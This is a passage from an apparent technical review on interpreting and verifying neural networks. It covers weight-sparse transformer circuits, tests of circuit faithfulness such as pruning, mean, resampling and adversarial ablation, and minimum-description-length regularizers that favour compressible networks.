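It seems to do this with two attention heads. When the model processes the token `set()`, one head copies the variable name `current` into that position as a label for the type. When `current` appears again, a head two layers later uses the name to locate `set()` and copies the type forward. The label is necessary because the token `set()` doesn't contain the variable's name.

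Gao and colleagues inferred these two steps from the circuit, which uses four query-key channels and three value channels, connected to the rest of the model by 100 edges. But several channels work together, and their explanation doesn't give each one a separate role. According to OpenAI, such partial explanations can still be used to predict the model's behaviour.

In the more complex tasks, concepts are generally still spread over several nodes that also do other work, although less so than in dense models. Some nodes also carry information in the size of their signal. To test how often this matters, Gao and colleagues replaced each node in a circuit with a step function that can output only two values, and adjusted those values to keep the task loss low. This often worked, but not for every task. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, which correspond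 to being outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Circuits with two-valued nodes could be easier to verify, because a proof could treat all inputs that produce the same pattern of values as a single case. At a fixed model size, keeping more nonzero weights made nodes easier to reduce to two values, even though it made circuits larger.

### Describing one weight at a time

Three circuits cover a tiny part of a model, and Gao and colleagues chose them for their simplicity. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead picked nonzero weights at random from the feed-forward layers and examined whether a short description could capture when each one matters across all kinds of text.

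They set the weight to zero, run the model on a large body of text, and record where its predictions change most. A language model then receives those places, with eight tokens of context on either side, and writes a small Python function that should return "true" wherever the weight matters. It makes 100 attempts per weight. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the selected function checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`.

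To score a function, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim apply two checks. The first, recovery, restores the weight only where the function returns "true" and measures how much of the damage this repairs. The second, inverse, restores it only where the function returns "false". If $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ the losses with the weight restored in the "true" and "false" places, then

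$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it at the positions where the function returns "true" lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 90 percent. If restoring it at all other positions lowers the loss to 2.3409, inverse is 10 percent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require a good description to have a recovery of at least 75 percent and an inverse of at most 25 percent. They also reject any function that returns "true" at more than half of all positions, because otherwise a function that always returns "true" would get a perfect score without describing anything. A function that picked half the positions at random would get about 50 percent on both checks and fail.

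A description might fit only the text it came from, so they tested each one on text that the language model had not seen. In the strictest test, the average score over ten new samples had to pass reliably. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights with a passing description. Besides OpenAI's model, it covers two models that another researcher, Drori, trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on a broad mix of text.

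| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model, about 99% of weights zero | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, about 98% zero | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's advantage grows as the test gets stricter. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, up to 20 to 30 percent had a valid description in the sparse models, compared with 0 to 3 percent in the dense ones. Dense models also have very few individual weights with a large effect. The percentages can differ by about 30 points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the four transformers ranked in the same order with all four language models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim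 tried.

Looking at weights also revealed detail that looking at neurons does not. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero weights feeding into it. Their descriptions include separate weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among others. In the circuit for closing strings, the weight that carries the single-quote signal into its neuron scored 0.98 out of 1, while another weight into the same neuron, outside the circuit, scored 0.34.

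### What the descriptions leave out

Under the strictest test, 85 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model have no valid description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of the model's parameters do have an explanation if one includes those at zero, which do nothing, but this mostly reflects how sparse the model is.

Part of the gap comes from the method. The Python functions can test only nearby tokens, so they can't express "this word refers to a person" or track a condition over a long stretch of text. One weight in the string circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. When the functions could look only at the current token, the best description of this weight scored −0.98. When they could also look at the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. A more expressive language would probably improve the descriptions of some other weights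 too.

OpenAI did not release its training data, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a public collection of Python code instead. The model's loss on that collection is 2.34, whereas the sparse models that Gao and colleagues plot have losses of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 on their own data. The public code may therefore be a rather poor match for the training data, and some descriptions might change if the original data were used.

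A valid description also specifies when a weight matters but not what it does. If we know that a weight matters after `import`, we still don't know which predictions it raises or by how much, and a proof would need both.

The weights without descriptions tend to have small effects. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", and 66 of its 86 incoming weights had effects too small to measure. A reader can safely ignore such weights, but a worst-case proof has to include their effects, as the Max-of-4 networks showed. Sparse training has removed most of the small weights, but those that remain are still not negligible in a proof.

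### Readable circuits without a proved bound

No accuracy bound like those of Gross and colleagues exists for the sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues report that a circuit of nine edges closes strings, based on its low average loss on a sample of prompts with all other nodes set to their average values. A proof would have to cover every prompt in a stated class, with the other nodes set to their worst-case values (pessimal ablation). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, likewise cites tests with average values as confirmation that the circuits are necessary and sufficient. Researchers dispute whether such tests identify what the unpruned model computes.

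Nobody seems to have published a formal proof about a complete weight-sparse transformer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* comes closest, with an experiment on the quote and bracket circuits that OpenAI released. It replaces each circuit with a small ReLU network that imitates the circuit's decisions on a limited set of simplified inputs. A search then produces a short program meant to do the same thing, and an automatic solver checks whether the program and the ReLU network disagree on any input in the set.

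For brackets, the solver found no disagreement, so the program is provably equivalent to the imitation on that set. For quotes, the program had matched the circuit on every example used to select it, but the solver found a three-token counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. The program output a double quote, while the circuit and its imitation output a single quote. This rules out only programs built from one template, and another template might succeed. The proof for brackets applies only to the imitation, not to the sparse transformer or the full model from which the circuit came.

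The same paper's main result is a verified circuit for closing quotes in a densely trained model that the researcher modified. Like OpenAI's string circuit, it has an early feed-forward layer that recognizes the quote and a later attention head that copies its type. The paper lists starting from a weight-sparse model as future work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that formal guarantees of this general kind, including those of Gross et al. and Hadad et al., still work only on small models.

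Sparsity could remove most of the slack that made short proofs about dense networks useless, at least in the linear parts. A product of four dense matrices of width 2,048 has 2,048³ routes from a given channel at the start to a given channel at the end. The formula for compounding errors puts the worst case at the square root of that number, or about 93,000, times the typical case. If only 1 percent of the weights are nonzero, each channel has about 20 outgoing connections per layer. That leaves 20⁴/2,048, or about 78, routes between two given channels, so the worst case is only about 9 times the typical case.

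Real transformers are not linear, however, and two of their components undo some of this advantage. Before each layer, the models of Gao and colleagues divide all channels by a measure of their overall size, so even channels with no connection to the circuit can change the scale of the channels in it. Attention also multiplies queries by keys, both of which depend on the input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* dealt with the same two obstacles in a dense model by removing the normalization, which raised the loss by only 0.0087, and replacing the learned attention pattern of the head it verified with a fixed program. Nobody has reported making these changes to a weight-sparse transformer.

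## Whether a small circuit shows what the model computes

A circuit helps with verification only if it describes the model that people will run. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes what the unaltered network computes. For example, long multiplication is a short, readable procedure that gives the right answer to 7 × 8, but it does not faithfully describe a network that has memorized the multiplication table. Someone who believed the network used long multiplication would wrongly expect it to handle 17 × 18.

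A circuit can likewise be small, readable and accurate on its task and still misdescribe the model. Common definitions of faithfulness don't rule this out. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if ablating every edge outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. This definition doesn't test how the model reaches its answers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring an understandable algorithm that is a faithful simplification of the network's low-level details. Proofs need something closer to this. The coset explanation of the networks that combine rearrangements had passed its ablation tests, yet the proof built on it could guarantee no more than 0 percent accuracy.

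### Evidence for the sparse circuits

Gao and colleagues found that a circuit can do its task with all other nodes fixed at their average values, and that deleting the circuit makes the model fail, slightly more so for larger circuits. The failure is evidence against a second mechanism for the same task. If a model had two, a search for the smallest circuit would return only one, and deleting it would do little harm.

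*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a more thorough version of this check, which Wang and colleagues proposed. Let *C* be the circuit, *M* the full model and *F* the score on the task. For every part *K* of the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, so that the circuit and the model respond alike when both lose the same nodes. Gao and colleagues' deletion corresponds to the single case where *K* is the whole circuit. Their string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and therefore only 4,096 possible choices of *K*, few enough to try them all. For larger circuits, researchers have to sample.

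Gao and colleagues also defend fixing the nodes left out of a circuit at their average values. This can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal operation, but they expect that to hurt performance much more often than it helps. If so, the method should make circuits look too large, not too small. They prefer this method to activation patching, which gives the left-out nodes their values from a paired prompt. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. The nodes that copy the name therefore have the same values in both, so patching can't show that they matter.

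The argument about average values is convincing for a typical deletion, but a pruning search looks for the rare deletions that leave the model doing well on the task. A model with 1,000 nodes has about 10^301 possible sets of nodes to keep.

### A replication on simple stories

Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) tested how much this matters. Drori followed Gao and colleagues' training method closely, but trained transformers with only two layers on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. Drori had also trained the story models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later examined. One model was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The three sparse models had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, with the nonzero share ranging from one weight in 500 to one in 64.

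The model had three tasks. In the pronoun task, it completed sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". In the indirect-object task, the pronoun referred to the first of two people, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". In the question task, the model chose between a full stop and a question mark.

On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the three did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable. In one circuit for the indirect-object task, an attention head attends mainly to the start of the sentence, detects the gender of the name there, and raises or lowers the score for "him".

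Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter who seems to belong to Gao's team was surprised, since their experiments had generally shown the opposite. The difference limits how directly Drori's other findings apply to the original circuits.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn these pairings, and pruning doesn't change any weights. Even so, the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means it gave the assigned word a probability of about 95 percent out of the whole vocabulary. The real task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

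Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit is larger. Running the full model would also expose the circuit, because the full model doesn't produce the nonsense. This check doesn't help on a real task, where the circuit and the model both give the right answer but may reach it in different ways.

A commenter on Drori's post who works on a related method suggested an explanation, which is that a large network contains many nodes whose effects cancel, so a search over which nodes to delete can produce almost any result. Suppose three nodes add +4, −4 and +1 to the lead of "he" over "she". The full model has a lead of +1 and answers "he". If pruning keeps only the −4 node, the answer becomes "she". If it keeps only the +1 node, the lead matches the full model's exactly, although the circuit leaves out the two nodes with the largest effects.

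Earlier studies found that deleting the right parts of a network with random weights can produce good results on vision tasks. The search for which parts to delete may therefore create some of the computation that makes a pruned network succeed.

### Missing attention and changed meanings

Even for the real tasks, some circuits work differently from the model. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit contains none of the nodes that control where the head attends, so in the pruned model it attends equally to every token.

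The pruned model still succeeds because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an equal average over the sentence contains little except the name. But someone who read this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend more to the name than to other words. They would also expect the name's signal to fade in longer texts, because with equal attention its share falls from a seventh in a seven-token text to a hundredth in a 100-token text.

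Drori also compared the activity of individual nodes before and after pruning:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer node, indirect-object task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output, indirect-object task | Its sign at the last word depends on the gender of the first name | Its value at the last word does not depend on the first name |
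| Feed-forward output, question task | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not separate questions from statements |

Pruning can change what a node computes because it removes some of the node's inputs. The remaining connections keep their weights, but the node computes a different sum. A label such as "question detector" can then be accurate for the pruned model but wrong for the one that people would deploy. This is easy to test on any circuit by recording the same node's activations in both models.

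### One hundred pruning runs

Drori's most direct test was whether the circuits predict the model's behaviour on slightly different prompts. All the prompts used for pruning in the indirect-object task paired a man with a woman. Two rules give the right answer on such prompts, but they disagree when both people have the same gender:

| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
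|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her |
| Leo | Jose | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | him |

The correct rule is to match the pronoun to the first name's gender. The full sparse model, with 3,072 channels, gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89 percent on opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent on same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her". If it had chosen the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender, the right pronoun's probability on same-gender prompts would have been near zero. Drori concludes that the model must have used the correct rule, although the second name may have had a small influence, since the probability was eight points lower on same-gender prompts.

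Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting point of the search and the order of the data. Drori kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15 on the opposite-gender prompts, the target Gao and colleagues used. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. They implemented the wrong rule, so a researcher who studied one of them would have predicted the opposite of what the model does on those prompts.

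The runs also produced conflicting circuits. All 77 circuits came from the same weights and did well on the same prompts, so those that behaved in opposite ways on new prompts can't all describe the model correctly. The exact share of failures is less informative, because Drori tuned the search settings once and reused them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice could have affected many of them.

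### How normalization can amplify a remnant

Part of the problem may come from layer normalization, which in its simplest form divides every channel by the residual stream's overall size:

$$\hat h_i = \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, and the overall size of the stream is 10. After normalization, their joint contribution is 20 × 0.5 / 10 = 1. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes, they add 1 in total. But pruning also removes most of the other activity in the stream, so its overall size might fall to 1. The two nodes would then contribute 1 after normalization, so they would seem to be enough even though the full model uses 20 nodes to get the same contribution.

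Drori found that the stream entering the final normalization is smaller in pruned models. One can remove the effect by using the full model's divisors in the pruned one. In the example, the two nodes would then contribute only 0.1. With the divisors frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. It improved the answers on same-gender prompts for the model with 3,072 channels but, to Drori's surprise, made them worse for the model with 1,024. Drori still considers freezing the right choice in principle.

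### What the replication leaves standing

Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. Extracting a bad circuit from a sparse model doesn't make its weights any less sparse. Drori mainly advises against judging circuits only by their size and task loss, since improving these scores can make explanations more misleading. Switching to zero ablation had improved both scores. In hindsight, Drori thinks using average values instead of zeros might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

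That weakens the case for sparsity, because the claim that sparse models have much smaller circuits rests on the same kind of pruning. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then comparing sparse and dense models again. Finding such a measure is difficult. Drori tried ranking nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was deleted, then checking how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but the missing nodes were often active nearly everywhere and had no obvious meaning. They may only keep the model in its normal operating range, in which case a good explanation might treat them as constants.

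The replication doesn't show that Gao and colleagues' hand-studied circuits are wrong, since those came from larger models trained on code and a search with average values. Their bracket circuit also correctly predicted how the full model would fail on long lists and stray brackets, a kind of support that Drori's circuits lacked. The string-closing circuit has less support of this kind, and the pruning test alone isn't enough reason to treat its nine edges as the whole mechanism.

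This problem also arises outside pruned sparse models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies auxiliary networks that researchers train to imitate a model's layers in a more readable form. In a small logical network with a known mechanism, these auxiliary networks could match the outputs while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, so the explanation no longer showed the chain.

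### From average values to the worst case

Most tests of faithfulness keep the circuit running and change everything else. They differ mainly in the values they give the nodes outside it:

| Test | Values of the nodes outside the circuit |
|---|---|
| Optimal ablation | Constants chosen to make the loss as low as possible |
| Mean ablation | Their averages |
| Resampling | Their values on other inputs |
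| Causal scrubbing | Their values on other inputs, while nodes inside the circuit also exchange values |
| Stochastic ablation | A random mixture of deleted and intact |
| Adversarial ablation | The most damaging mixture that a search can find |
| Proof with pessimal ablation | The worst values possible |

The order is only approximate, because causal scrubbing also tests claims about the nodes inside the circuit, which adversarial ablation does not test. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six ways in which the set-up of such experiments varies and found that the scores of published circuits depend heavily on them.

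*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes the most lenient approach and reports smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. The reasoning is that a badly chosen constant can itself do damage, making an unimportant node look important. But a constant chosen to help the circuit can also hide what the circuit is missing.

Resampling is a stricter test than mean ablation. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 3, and a node outside the circuit adds either +10 or −10 to that lead, equally often. The node adds 0 on average, so mean ablation leaves the lead at 3. Resampling gives the node its value from a random input, so the lead is 13 half the time and −7 the other half, which shows that the node can't be left out of the circuit.

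Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues turn this idea into a test of the whole explanation in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Every explanation implies that certain values are interchangeable. If a channel in the string circuit only records whether the opening quote was single or double, its value on one double-quoted text should work just as well on any other double-quoted text. Causal scrubbing makes all such exchanges at once, replaces the values of nodes that supposedly don't matter with their values on random inputs, and measures whether the model still behaves as before.

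Gao and colleagues say that some version of this test will be needed for full confidence in their circuits, and that the circuits don't fully pass it. Values that should be interchangeable are interchangeable in only some of the tasks. In early experiments, the circuits also held up much worse when the other nodes were set to random values instead of average ones, though Gao and colleagues don't think using averages makes the circuits much less faithful.

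### Random and adversarial deletions

Even causal scrubbing reports an average over exchanges, and it can miss a rare combination that breaks the circuit. The commenter who explained the nonsense circuit suggested choosing the combination on purpose. Let $\mu_i$ be the average value of a node outside the circuit and $x_i$ its normal value. The test sets the node to

$$m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\mu_i, \qquad 0 \le m_i \le 1$$

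Mean ablation sets every $m_i$ to 0. Stochastic ablation picks the $m_i$ at random, while adversarial ablation searches for the values that raise the loss most.

In the earlier example, three nodes add +4, −4 and +1 to the lead. Suppose their averages are zero and the circuit contains only the last node. If both other nodes are deleted, the lead is +1 and the circuit passes. If an adversary deletes only the node that adds +4, the lead falls to −3 and the circuit fails. Deleting each node outside the circuit with a probability of one half would produce this combination a quarter of the time. But if there were 20 such nodes and only one combination of deletions were harmful, random deletion would produce it about once in a million attempts.

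Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use adversarial ablation in a method that splits a network's weight matrices into simple parts. They call a set of parts mechanistically faithful if the parts that matter for an input are enough to compute the output, whichever of the other parts are ablated. Their earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), used random ablations. In a post about the 2026 paper, the team reports that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which parts of a 67-million-parameter language model really contribute to an output. They think this casts doubt on most other methods for finding circuits.

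According to the commenter, however, an adversary that can tailor its choices to each input can break even a faithful circuit by lining up random noise. The team therefore makes it choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs. A proof can't impose this limit, because the small weights outside the circuit may happen to line up on any particular input, so a circuit can pass the adversarial test and still give a vacuous bound.

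One can also search for the worst input instead of the worst deletion. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published language-model circuits by searching for the inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the full model's.

Hadad and colleagues replace the search with a proof. They join the network and a copy of its circuit into one larger network, so that an ordinary verifier can bound the difference between their outputs. The verifier checks either all inputs in a small neighbourhood or all values that nodes outside the circuit can take for inputs in that neighbourhood. On four image datasets, circuits that had passed a test on sampled inputs stayed close to the model throughout the neighbourhood in only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of cases. Circuits found with mean ablation stayed close across the full range of values for the outside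 nodes in 33 to 63 percent of cases.

When Hadad and colleagues had the verifier approve every deletion during the search, all the resulting circuits passed, and they were hardly larger. For handwritten digits, the circuits that had to agree on all nearby inputs averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for those tested on samples. The search took about ten minutes per circuit instead of a third of a second, and up to an hour and a half for the colour photographs. The networks were small image classifiers, and the proofs cover only inputs close to the chosen images.

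### Stable circuits can still be wrong

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of example images, such as photographs of dogs, and any method that finds a circuit from such a set. It guarantees that the circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the images. This is not a proof of faithfulness, although the title might suggest one.

To get it, they run the method 1,000 times, each time leaving out every image with a probability of 60 percent. A neuron enters the circuit if the runs show with high confidence that the method selects it more than 95 percent of the time. Neurons without a clear verdict stay out. If *p* is the probability of leaving out an image and τ the required share of votes, the guarantee covers edits up to a size of

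$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the fraction is 1.17, so *r* is 1. At best, this covers a change to one image. (The formal theorem requires fewer than *r* edits, which would allow none.)

A circuit that changes with every new set of examples is unlikely to be the model's mechanism, but a stable method can still return the same wrong circuit every time. In Drori's experiment, every prompt used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so randomly leaving some of them out could never expose the rule that takes the opposite of the second name's gender.

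*Certified Circuits* also reports accuracy figures that show its circuits are far from faithful to the model. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full model classifies 9 percent correctly, while the certified circuits reach 94 percent on images of their own class. A faithful circuit would make the model's mistakes too, although Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. High accuracy on one class is also easy to get, since a circuit that answered "dog" to every picture would score 100 percent on dogs. On ordinary photographs of other classes, the certified circuits classify only 1 percent correctly, compared with 83 percent for the full model.

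## Regularizers that favour compressible mechanisms

Gao and colleagues made transformers sparse by limiting the number of connections, and the L1 penalty that helped exact verifiers limits the total size of the weights. Both methods are regularizers, which favour one kind of solution among those that fit the data. A more general regularizer would favour the simplest network, measured by how few bits it takes to write down. Researchers have worked on this since the early 1990s, mostly to make networks perform better on new data, and its effect on proofs is less clear.

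### Bits for the network and bits for the data

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down under a fixed code. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model *M* of some data *D* with the smallest total

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where the first term is the bits for the model and the second is the bits for the data once the model is known. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), explain this with a sender and a receiver. Both have the inputs, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits a correction for each output. A better network needs shorter corrections but may take more bits to send.

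The first term is the regularizer. For a classifier or language model, the second term is the ordinary loss. If the model gave the correct answer probability *p*, encoding that answer takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is 1/2 and 10 bits when *p* is 1/1,024.

Suppose a network has 1,000,000 possible connections and only 1,000 nonzero weights. The position of one weight takes about 20 bits, so listing all the positions one by one takes about 19,900. But the order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 8,500 bits and leaves

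$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 11{,}400$$

If each value takes another 16 bits, the whole network takes about 27,400 bits. A dense network of the same size takes 16 million, nearly 600 times as many.

Each connection in the sparse network therefore takes about 27 bits to describe, and it is worth keeping if it shortens the description of the training data by more than that. With 10 billion training tokens, it only has to lower the loss by about three billionths of a bit per token. So on large data sets, minimizing the total description length can keep weights that each barely lower the loss, and these are the weights that weaken worst-case proofs. To train a network that is easier to verify, one would have to count the bits for the model more heavily than in standard MDL.

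### What each penalty rewards

Suppose a mechanism can be implemented with four weights of either (1, 0, 0, 0) or (½, ½, ½, ½). Weight decay (L2) penalizes the sum of squares, which is 1 in both cases, so it does not discourage spreading the mechanism over more connections. L1 and L0 penalties both favour the sparse version, since the sum of absolute values (L1) is 1 for the sparse version and 2 for the spread-out one, and the number of nonzero weights (L0) is 1 and 4 respectively.

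A rank penalty can conflict with an L0 penalty. A four-by-four matrix with 16 equal nonzero entries has rank one, so the rank penalty favours it over the identity matrix, which has rank four. L0 favours the identity matrix because only four of its entries are nonzero.

| Regularizer | What it favours | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (weight decay) | Small weights, however many | Number of connections, precision |
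| L1 | Few weights, and small ones | Precision |
| L0 | Few connections | Size and precision of the weights that remain |
| Low rank | Matrices built from a few simple patterns | Whether the matrix is dense |
| Counting bits | Anything the code can express briefly | Patterns the code has no short way to express |

Rank is a whole number, so it gives training no direction in which to adjust the weights. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, use a smooth substitute, the spectral entropy. They divide each singular value of a matrix by the sum of all of them, which gives fractions $\bar\sigma_i$ that add up to 1, and penalize

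$$H = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \log \bar\sigma_i$$

The quantity $e^H$ acts as an effective rank. It is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero and 4 if four are equal and the rest are zero. Low rank is useful for some proofs. For example, the shortest proofs about the Max-of-4 networks relied on a nearly rank-one attention table.

Hinton and van Camp show that weight decay is a crude way of counting bits. If the sender codes all weights to the same precision, using a code designed for a bell curve centred on zero, the number of bits for a weight grows with the square of the weight. They call the uniform precision "a terrible waste of bits" because a network can often tolerate large errors in some of its weights.

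DeMoss and colleagues make the same point with a simple formula. A positive weight that can be at most λ and comes in steps of δ can store

$$I = \log_2 \frac{\lambda}{\delta}$$

bits. With a maximum of 1 and steps of 0.01, that is 6.6 bits. Halving the maximum saves one bit, but if the steps also become half as large, it saves nothing. Weight decay limits λ and leaves δ free.

### Searching for networks that take few bits

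*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025) compares direct bit-counting with L1, L2 and no regularizer. The networks read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol. The six tasks are small artificial languages. In the simplest, each string is a run of a's followed by equally many b's. Others consist of matched brackets, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), or a tiny fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

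Their code covers a network's units, connections and activation functions, and writes each weight as a fraction. A weight of 0.02234 takes more bits than the larger weight 0.1, because it is written as 1,117/50,000 rather than 1/10.

This bit count has no gradient, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score best. Each run took up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores. For every task they already had a network that solves it, the "golden network", and they put a copy in the starting population. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the search keeps a good solution under each objective, and gives less evidence about whether a search could find one.

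This is how far the test loss of the selected network was above the theoretical optimum, in percent:

| Task | MDL | L1 | L2 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
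| Fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

(The negative figure is possible because the test set is finite. The networks without a regularizer still had a limit on their size, three times the description length of the golden network.)

On the last three tasks, MDL also produced much shorter networks than the golden ones. Its network for English took 414 bits, compared with 870 for the golden network and 1,215 for the L1 network. When Abudy and colleagues fixed the structure and let only the weights change, all four methods came within 1.3 percent of the optimum on the first three tasks. On English, L2 was 39.3 percent above the optimum, compared with 0.8 percent for MDL.

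They also ran ordinary gradient training from golden networks on the first three tasks, without MDL. L1 and L2 did more harm than no regularizer. On the task with one kind of bracket, the test loss started 0.8 percent above the optimum and ended 5.0 percent above it with L1, 4.4 percent with L2 and 1.0 percent with neither. The weights took 148 bits to encode at the start and about 5,000 at the end, whichever regularizer was used. This increase is partly an artefact of the encoding, since even a tiny adjustment turns 1/10 into a fraction with a long numerator and denominator.

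Abudy and colleagues argue that penalties on weight size fail because small weights can "smuggle" information through their precise values. The digits of a weight such as 0.000731942 can encode a message even though the weight adds little to an L1 or L2 penalty. Sparsity doesn't prevent this either, because a network could in principle store its entire training text in the digits of a single weight.

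Information hidden in low-order digits is a greater problem for interpreting a network than for proving worst-case bounds. Later layers have to amplify the digits to use them, and an upper bound that multiplies the sizes of all the weights along the way already accounts for this amplification. But a count of nonzero weights could make such a network look far simpler than it is.

Abudy and colleagues think that smaller networks may be easier to analyse, but they did not test this or apply their method to transformers. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built a differentiable MDL objective for transformers, using a code that is short when the weights cluster around a few shared values. They proved that, as the transformers grow, the best value of such an objective comes within a constant number of bits of the best that any computable code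 of the same general form could achieve, whatever the data.

Their test was parity, that is, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Shaw and colleagues constructed one transformer by hand and trained another from a random start:

| Network | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new, harder strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 870 | 100% | 100% |
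| Trained with the MDL objective | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Trained with the ordinary loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |

Guessing gives 50 percent. The objective strongly favours the hand-built network, but gradient training didn't find anything like it. In a smaller experiment with a two-layer network, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the failure to the clusters merging into one broad cluster during training. A good measure of simplicity is therefore not enough if the optimizer can't reach the simple solutions.

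### Noise as a limit on stored information

Hinton and van Camp wanted to penalize precision in a way that worked with gradient training, so they added random noise to every weight during training. A network can't rely on the third decimal of a weight if noise changes the second decimal on every run. Training adjusts both the average value of each weight and the amount of noise added to it.

Suppose sender and receiver expect weights to follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with average μ and noise of standard deviation σ then takes

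$$\log_2\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1}{2\ln 2}$$

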